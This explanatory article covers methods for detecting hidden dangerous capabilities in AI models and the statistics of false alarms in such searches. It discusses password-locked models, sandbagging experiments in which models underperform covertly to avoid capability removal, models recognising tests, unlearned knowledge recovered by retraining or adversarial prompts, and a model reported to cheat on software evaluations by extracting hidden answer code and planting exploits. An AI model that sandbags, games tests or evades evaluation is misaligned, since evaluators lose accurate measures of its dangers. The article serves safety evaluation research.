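# Detecting Hidden Dangerous Capabilities in Trained AI Models, and the False Alarms Such Searches Produce

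## What a hidden capability is and what counts as a false alarm

In AI safety, a hidden capability is an ability that a trained AI model has under some reasonable prompt or condition that its evaluators do not know. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which take in a text (the prompt) and produce another. These models acquire their abilities from training on very large collections of text, not from hand-written instructions, so developers have to run experiments to find out what a model can do.

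Some of these abilities are hazardous, so developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks in fields such as computer intrusion or biology. Many safety plans take effect only when a model scores above some level on these evaluations, as Taylor, Black and colleagues note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). If a score comes out too low, a model that gives real help with biosynthesis or cyberattacks can reach the public with too few safeguards and too little monitoring, as *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international scientific meeting, cites a smaller case that has already happened. A system consistently gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only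 after its release.

A search can also produce a false alarm by reporting an ability, or a concealment, that is not there. Failing to find something real is called a miss. Counting either kind of error requires a definition of what the search was looking for, and researchers have been rather casual about defining it.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines hidden capabilities informally. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a particular party, such as the developer or an outside auditor, if such a prompt exists and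 that party does not know it, so a capability hidden from the auditor may be known to the developer.

In their example, the task is to translate single French words into English. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't contain a French-English dictionary, because any model able to look things up would then count as a translator.

This definition covers what a person could get out of a model by typing to it. It leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a usually small set of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but it matters for models whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. Evaluators of those models also have to consider what a little training could bring out.

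Other definitions set the bar elsewhere. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance clears a baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

Here $q$ is a question from the task, $p$ a prompt, $m$ the score of model $M$ and $\tau$ the baseline; the result must also hold when the wording changes slightly. A model that does well with one prompt in a thousand fails this test, though it has the capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. (*The Master Key Hypothesis* uses a separate word, "latent", for abilities that prompting or steering can bring out.) For hazards, the "some prompt" standard seems right, because someone bent on misuse needs only one prompt that works, whatever the average score.

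The "some prompt" standard still allows false alarms. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) discuss a similar standard, which they call the orthodox analysis. It holds that a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it does so reliably. They object that reliable success may be a coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen these same vases before with their labels, so he is recognising the vases rather than detecting forgeries. Likewise, a model told to answer "57" to every question will be right when asked for 23 + 34, but that doesn't show it can add. On their own account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they define trying in terms suited to machine learning.

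Memorisation is the version of Kevin's trick that troubles evaluators in practice. If the training text contained the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect recall alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore requires contamination-aware reporting before a score can be read as capability.

Even a genuine capability does not by itself make a model dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The second claim is sound, but the first assumes that the test drew out the model's best performance.

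### Why absence is hard to prove

A model has a capability if at least one reasonable prompt reliably elicits it. An evaluator can establish this by finding one such prompt and ruling out coincidence. Showing that a model lacks the capability would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt, and no evaluator can try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows $10^{100}$ prompts of twenty fragments. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones to test, and small differences between them can matter a great deal. Harding and Sharadin list gains from putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, sampling the answer differently, and even splitting the text into different fragments.

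*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that policymakers should treat results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin above them. Taylor and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they needed some models they could be sure concealed nothing. They could not reliably verify that a model had truly lost an ability, so they accepted only models whose scores were at most five percentage points below the originals'.

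An ability that prompts can't bring out may still return with more training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examines unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In one test on a small model, Yi-6B, the experimenters tried to restore the knowledge with adversarial prompts, with jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training), with examples in the prompt, and by storing the weights at lower precision. None of these worked, but retraining brought the knowledge back. An auditor limited to prompts would have reported that the ability was gone. Under the definition of possession above, that report would have been correct as far as anyone could tell.

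An ability that a model shows after training may not have been there before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that widens the set of behaviours a model can reach. The two common kinds of training, imitation of examples and reinforcement learning (training on rewards), can each do either.

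Accuracy does not settle the question either. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score, and both can improve as the training data grow. They propose to measure how much information training writes into the model:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\right]$$

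The first term is the model's prediction error (its loss) on each training example just before it learns from that example. The second is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum is large when the model had a lot to learn. Training should need to add little information to bring out a latent ability, and more to teach a new one. The paper's argument so far rests on theorems and toy models, so it offers a promising way to state the problem but is not yet a tool for auditors.

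### Why a model may not show what it can do

The most ordinary cause is a poor prompt. The wording may be unclear, the format may be unfamiliar, or the model may respond to an irrelevant detail. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Developers deliberately train models to refuse hazardous requests, which changes the models' answers but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. This is why a model should be tested both before and after its safeguards are added, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends. Taylor and colleagues add that training a model not to refuse may remove only the open refusals and leave covert underperformance in their place.

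Shallow unlearning has a similar effect. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the display of knowledge that remains in the network. The survey *SoK* (2025) cites an attack that recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the prompt, without access to the model's parameters. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), neither the paper's new method nor the earlier ones withstood fine-tuning attacks of 200 steps. The Yi-6B result shows that some unlearning is deep enough to resist prompting, so an evaluator who knows only that an ability was "unlearned" knows little about how hard it is to recover.

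A model may also show an ability only when its input contains a trigger, a string or format that switches the ability on. Usually someone has added the trigger deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer who hides abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

The last cause is sandbagging, in which the model itself hides its ability by underperforming on a test. Some models already have some of the abilities this requires. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests that still work on such models among its priorities.

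*Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a direct incentive to underperform on a dangerous-capability test. The experimenters instruct it to help as many users as possible, and tell it to underperform covertly because a high score would lead to modifications that end this work. They then tell it that it has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers go through capability removal, and they measure what it does with the next question. Because the instruction to underperform is explicit, a low score shows that a model can sandbag under pressure, but is weaker evidence of whether one would do so unprompted.

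### Can it, is it hiding it, does it generally do it

These causes all produce the same low score. If an evaluator then finds a way to raise it, the meaning of that result depends on which of three questions the search was meant to answer.

| Question | What a positive result has to establish | A typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can the model do X? | Reliable success under at least one reasonable prompt or condition | A high score that comes from memorised answers |
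| Concealment: is the model concealing X? | A gap between ability and display, plus a reason to attribute the gap to concealment | An honest model that gets better with training |
| Pattern: does the model show X in general? | X at a stated frequency across a stated range of inputs | One striking transcript out of thousands |

To show that a model has a capability, it is enough to find one condition under which it succeeds. A claim about what the model generally does depends on how often it does it, so each failed prompt counts as much as a successful one. If a red team, a group hired to attack the model, extracts a working exploit once in 10,000 attempts, it may have a true positive for capability, provided it can repeat the success. The same transcript is almost no evidence that the model generally writes exploits. For the most harmful outputs, a single case may still be enough to act on,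 as Harding and Sharadin allow, because the harm is large regardless of how common the behaviour is.

Concealment is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on knowing what the model can do. *Propensities Please* notes that sandbagging is measured relative to an ability that may be unknown. Even after evaluators find a gap between ability and performance, they still have to explain it.

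In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one model, Baobab, had been trained to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, but not to hide anything. When the experimenters trained it on a few correct answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its score went up. This is a true positive for capability, because with a little help the model did better than its first score suggested, but a false alarm for concealment, because it had nothing to hide. The paper does not establish why Baobab improved. A few examples can hardly teach much science, and Donoway and colleagues note that models pick up the expected format early in training, separately from any new ability, so a plausible guess is that Baobab learned something about how to format its answers.

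The two findings also call for different responses. An evaluator who only wants an accurate score can train every model and report the higher number without asking why it rose. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in its summary of the experiment, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

An evaluator can find evidence of concealment without first restoring the ability. Neuropsychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use forced-choice questions. A patient who cannot remember scores at chance, so one who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models instructed to underperform. The models did not score well below chance, because they favoured particular answer positions instead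 of avoiding the correct answers. A below-chance score is still strong evidence of concealment, but a model that does not produce one may also be hiding an ability.

### Models with a known secret

To measure how often a search method errs, researchers need to test it on models whose hidden capabilities, if any, they already know. They don't have this knowledge about ordinary models, so they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study mice or fruit flies in place of people.

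The password-locked model of Greenblatt and colleagues is the standard case for hidden capabilities. Its construction takes a strong model, a weak model and a password. For each question $x$ in a training set, the builders collect an answer from each of the two models, and then assemble the data:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

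The builders train one model on both halves, so that it gives strong answers when the password surrounds the question and imitates the weak model otherwise. For programming tasks, they started with Deepseek-7B-Coder, a coding model with seven billion parameters, and used Pythia-1B, with one billion, as the weak model. They first trained the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task.

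The password that unlocks a model's full ability can be a formatting detail. Taylor and colleagues locked a model called Oak so that it showed its full ability when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The password for another model, Cedar, was a string of reserved symbols at the start of the input. Both models had 70 billion parameters and had learned to imitate an eight-billion-parameter model when locked. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that also mentioned a couch and four chairs, Cedar gave the correct total of 11 with its password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, in a style much like that of the small model, which answered 6.

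The password lets the builders verify that the model has the hidden ability. If the score jumps when the password is entered, and the password carries no hints about the task, the model already had the ability. Taylor and colleagues required a replicable, statistically significant gain of at least ten percentage points on 100 questions. Experimenters can then give the model to people who do not know the password and count what they find. In the original experiments, fine-tuning on a few good answers often recovered most of the locked performance.

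Unlocking a model with a password shows that it has a hidden capability, but no comparable test shows that a model lacks one, so such experiments rely on rules like the five-point limit to decide which models count as honest.

Password-locked models also differ from models that hide capabilities naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a lock can be a simple hard-coded condition, while natural hiding may depend on context in far more complicated ways. Their strong answers came from a model trained specifically for the task, which may make the hidden ability easier to elicit than it would naturally be. The AI Security Institute observes that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch. Error rates from password-locked models therefore apply mainly to those models, and it is unclear whether they are too high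 or too low for others.

### Error rates and the base rate

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is nothing to find. The p-value is the probability, if that claim is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A textbook chapter, *Testing*, illustrates this with a simulated coin that comes up heads 59 times in 100. The probability that a fair coin would land at least this far from 50 heads, in either direction, is 0.089. This p-value is above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the experimenter does not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But the coin was biased, since the simulation had set its probability of heads at 0.6. With 100 tosses, the test detects a coin like this a little less than half the time, so a high p-value is a poor reason to conclude that an ability is absent.

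A ten-point gap is not enough for a locked model to qualify, because the difference must also be statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues tested this with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right in one run and wrong in the other. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 15 right only with the password and 5 right only without it. The gap is ten points and the p-value is about 0.04, so the model qualifies. If those counts are 20 and 10, the gap is still ten points, but the p-value is about 0.10 and the model does not qualify.

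The choice of null hypothesis deserves as much care as the threshold. For Baobab, "training leaves the score unchanged" was false, so rejecting it would not have been a statistical error, but interpreting the rejection as concealment would have been a mistake. A test for concealment needs a null hypothesis such as "the score rises no more than an honest model's would". This requires a reference model that is known to conceal nothing and has gone through the same training.

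A test's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of cases with nothing to find that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. An evaluator who gets a positive result wants to know the test's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision can't be calculated from the other two rates alone, because it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tested candidates that have the property.

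Suppose an evaluator screens 1,000 candidates, which might be models, tasks or suspected trigger phrases, and 1% of them have the property the evaluator is looking for. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which many people would consider good.

| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
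| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The search returns 9 true hits and about 50 false ones. Its precision is 9 / 58.5, or about 15%. In general, with base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

About 85% of the hits here are false, though people often mistake the 5% for that share. Statistical corrections for long lists of tests limit either the chance of any false alarm (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of false alarms among the hits (the false discovery rate).

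Positive results are still informative. In this example, a flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by $s/f = 18$, which raises the probability from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 6.5. Most flagged candidates are still false alarms after a single good test because real ones are so rare to begin with. To reach even 50% precision at this base rate, the evaluator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% without losing sensitivity.

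A test's precision on model organisms therefore does not carry over to the field, though its sensitivity and false-alarm rate may if the models are similar enough. Two of the five models in the main test by Taylor and colleagues were sandbaggers, a base rate of 40%. The test in the example would have a precision of about 92% on such a set, but 15% in a search where one candidate in a hundred is real. Nobody has measured the base rate of natural hidden capabilities, so a test's precision in searches for them can't be calculated.

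## Searching with prompts and automated red-teaming

The easiest way to look for a hidden capability is to change the prompt and try again. Evaluators can do this without access to the model's weights, and a success is direct evidence of the capability.

A prompt search often starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These can give the model a role or specify how much detail to include. Evaluators also add worked examples to show what a good answer looks like. Tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser let the model do things it can't do by writing alone. Because a chatbot normally picks each fragment of text at random from a list of likely ones, evaluators can also run the same prompt many times and get different answers.

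Many safety tests skip repeated sampling. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that tests of resistance to harmful requests mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most likely next token. Chatbots don't usually work this way, and a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in real use. If a prompt works with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a single try will miss it in 99 cases out of 100, and 100 tries will miss it in about 37. After 300 failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the prompt works less than about 1% of the time, but this is little evidence about any other prompt.

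Small differences in set-up can also change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying the chat template (the formatting that marks who is speaking), the numerical precision and the filter on allowed text fragments. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable versions with a system prompt, and fell to 47% when they left the system prompt out. An evaluator who ran only that last version would have judged the model much safer than one who ran any of the others.

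### Letting a model run the search

People invent prompts slowly and tend to try the ones they already have in mind. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write adversarial inputs for another, and automated red-teaming has since become a loop. An agent, meaning a language model that works through many steps on its own, proposes a behaviour or ability that the target model might have. It writes queries to elicit this and reads the target's answers. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answers, and the agent revises its queries or tries a new idea until its budget runs out.

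Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a "scientist" model choose what to look for in a target model. The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the target. A filter discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, and the target attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a capability if the target succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

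With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each. Around a fifth of new proposals were still passing the filter at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automated judge's scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement), but the judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. Agreement was lowest on tasks people rated "very difficult", which is a problem for finding dangerous capabilities because they usually involve hard tasks.

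One of the successes Lu and colleagues report illustrates the problem. The task was to identify a solid from three flat views, and the side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, five units tall in total. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid, three units high, with a total height of five. But a pyramid seen from the side has no rectangle under it, and it can't have two heights. A generous reader might take the answer's "base" to be a block underneath the pyramid, but the answer would still be hard to call a clear success. The task itself also seems to be at fault, since its front view appears to imply a different total height.

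Other systems start from a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. An agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, then writes scenarios that might provoke it. In each scenario, an agent plays the user and simulates the results of any tools. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

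To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues made ten model organisms by giving ordinary Claude models system prompts that told them to behave oddly in some way. They ran 50 conversations with each model organism and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated the whole exercise three times. Bloom distinguished the two in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the experimenters read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

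Bloom also produced many hits on the ordinary models. Its automated summary for one of them reported a 42% rate of "hard-coding" (writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem) and described this as a meaningful alignment risk. Another summary reported a 14% rate of deliberately poor work on AI safety research. Nobody knows the true rates in these models, so nobody can say how many of the hits were false alarms. But an evaluator who ran Bloom on a suspect model without a reference model for comparison could easily have taken a 42% rate as proof that the behaviour was planted.

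### What the detection rates in AuditBench count

The largest set of models for testing such agents is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. These are habits rather than dangerous abilities, so the results apply to hidden capabilities only by analogy. The researchers planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

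The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had generated 25,000 tokens (text fragments), then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge found that any guess matched. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than it did with chat, and in two thirds of the runs it never tried. Most of the benefit seems to come from the variety of inputs, which agents don't produce on their own.

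Success also depended heavily on how the builders had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which type best resembles future models. A failed search by one of these agents is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden in a model.

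False alarms are harder to assess. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The scoring is also lenient, because a run with one right guess out of ten counts as a full success. If exactly one guess matched in each successful run, fewer than 6% of all guesses were right even with the best tool. Some guesses scored as wrong may have been true, since the builders did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

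Guessing without ever speaking to the models would also score above zero. Three of the 14 planted behaviours are obvious things to suspect in a chatbot: flattery, excessive deference and self-promotion. A list of ten guesses that always included these three would succeed on 21% of the models, provided the judge accepted the wording. That is close to the average on the hardest type. A better test would include some models with no planted behaviour and let the agent answer that it had found nothing.

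Automated searches can also miss things because the target recognises that it is being tested. Gupta and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they compared, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, repeatedly showed signs of recognising the test. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to another auditing agent, makes its scenarios more realistic.

### Picking the best of many prompts

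Suppose that a model can answer half of a large pool of questions, and that an evaluator tries 16 new prompts which make no difference at all. Each prompt gets its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or five percentage points. Some of the 16 scores will be above 50% by luck, and the evaluator will naturally report the highest. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the best of these useless prompts will look about 9 points better than the model is.

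There is also a 37% chance that at least one of them will score 60 or more. Taylor and colleagues set ten points as the minimum gain for a working password, and this calculation shows why they also asked for the gain to be replicable.

A capability needs only one prompt that works, so the evaluator needs to know how well the best prompt works. The score used to select that prompt overstates its performance.

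In practice, evaluators usually put the same questions to every prompt, which makes the problem smaller. A score depends partly on which questions the evaluator happened to draw and partly on whether the model happened to get each of them right. If all the prompts share the questions, luck in the draw raises or lowers every score together, and only luck in the answers can put one prompt ahead of another. Let $\pi$ be the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. The variance for a single question then splits into a shared part and a part that differs between prompts:

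$$0.25 = \operatorname{Var}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]$$

Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance shared across prompts is 0.16, and the remaining variance is 0.09. On 100 questions, the random variation between prompts has a standard error of 3 points instead of 5, and the best of 16 prompts appears about 5.3 points better than it is.

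The size of this reduction depends on the model. If the model answered every question at random, reusing the questions would make no difference. If it gave identical answers whatever the prompt, all 16 scores would be equal and picking the highest would not inflate the result.

| Useless prompts tried | Average overstatement, new questions for each | Average overstatement, same questions (90%/10% example) |
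|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 5.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 16 | 8.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 9.7 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of prompts, but an automated loop can try a thousand. Reusing questions also means that all the prompts share the same luck. In the example, this shared luck has a standard error of 4 points, and if the 100 questions happen to be easy, every prompt will look good, however many the evaluator tries. The simplest remedy for both problems is to rerun the winning prompt on questions that were not used to choose it. The new score can still be too high or too low by chance, but it is no longer biased upwards.

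### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes correct marking, and automated judges make mistakes. Like any test, a judge has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, and one minus the false-alarm rate is called its specificity. The flagged rate is then

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

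$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of a model's answers as hazardous. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 30, of which about 10 are hazardous and 20 are false alarms, and it misses about one other hazardous answer.

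Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates in this example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of one in six. Most searches for dangerous behaviour involve rates far below that, so their raw figures will usually be too high.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. If specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate in the example would be zero, and if it were 99%, the rate would be 2.2%. Evaluators estimate specificity by having people label some answers and comparing the labels with the judge's. With 1,000 test answers and 100 labelled examples each of real hits and harmless answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.1% estimate itself. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the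 100 harmless examples. Labelling 1,000 of those would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points, while labelling more real hits would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot round to work out which kind of example needs more labels.

Beyer and colleagues observe that when an attack makes repeated attempts, each query gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. One common attack makes up to 60 attempts at each request. Suppose that a model refuses every time, and that the judge wrongly flags 2% of its refusals. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 60 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. The attack would then appear to succeed on about 70% of requests, even though the model refused them all.

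A judge's error rates also vary with the model being tested. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million answers, and the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. In those cases, either at least one judge was often wrong or the two applied different standards of harm.

A comparison with a reference model can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If both models give hazardous answers 1.1% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 98% on one and 96% on the other, the judge will flag about 3% of the first model's answers and 5% of the second's, although the models are equally dangerous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and says that using the same rates for several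 models needs justification. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

Agreement with human scores is a poor substitute for these error rates. Gupta and colleagues compared several judges with their own scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, which means it put the transcripts in much the same order as they did. The correlation doesn't give the judge's specificity, and 40 transcripts would be too few to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 95%. They had also refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models do better than the others.

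The correction estimates how many hits are real but doesn't identify them, so reading the flagged answers is usually better for a capability search. A person can read thirty transcripts in an afternoon or so, and one real success that the evaluator can repeat is enough to show that the model has the capability. Beyer and colleagues recommend manual screening for attacks with many attempts, and a check of around 100 examples for any new attack or defence. People also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same ones as the judge.

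### One transcript is not a pattern

A red-teaming loop that rewards striking answers will find some, but one striking answer doesn't show how the model generally behaves. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish failure cases, which are single instances, from failure modes, which are regularities that predict a model's outputs from its inputs. To claim a failure mode, an evaluator needs to reject a null hypothesis that specifies a rate. One of the paper's examples is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. A single long summary isn't enough to reject that hypothesis. Discovery agents without a proper statistical test often report patterns that aren't there, and their false discovery rates in the paper's experiments ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

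An experiment in AuditBench shows how striking examples can mislead an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditing agent that turns short written instructions into long test conversations, to produce about 318 transcripts for each model. They kept the 50 that a judge had scored as most concerning and bizarre, and the investigator could read summaries of these.

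The agent did slightly worse with the summaries, succeeding in 30.9% of runs compared with 35.5% without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised. The summaries did help with one behaviour, excessive deference to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it identified a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone.

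Agents can misidentify a model's behavior even from an accurate summary. One model had learned to become steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose an alarming behaviour turns up in one transcript out of 318. If the transcripts were a random sample of conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the behaviour's true frequency would run from about 0.01% to 1.7%. Even a rate in that range could be serious for a widely used model. But red-team conversations are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are not a random sample of ordinary use.

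Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it occurs. This is sensible, but Bloom, like Petri, uses conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. Bloom's agent keeps going until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns, so a rate of 30% does not mean that users will see the behaviour in 30% of their conversations.

The rate also depends on which model plays the user. For the growing-enthusiasm behaviour, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about 6 points on the ten-point scale when other models played the user, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. In a test of how much models favour themselves when acting as neutral judges, changing the evaluator's reasoning effort changed the ranking of most models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every version. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users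 to include the configuration when they cite Bloom's figures.

### Success by cheating

In tests of practical skills, a program often checks the result, which avoids many of the problems with judges. But the model may reach the right result in a way the test was not meant to allow. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models that can run code have many more opportunities to find unintended solutions.

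The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much this can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability on software tasks by a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

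| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

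Each treatment has its own bias. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, which is a false alarm for the ability under test. Counting it as a failure can produce a miss, because the model may also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Using the low figure on its own is risky in a hazard assessment.

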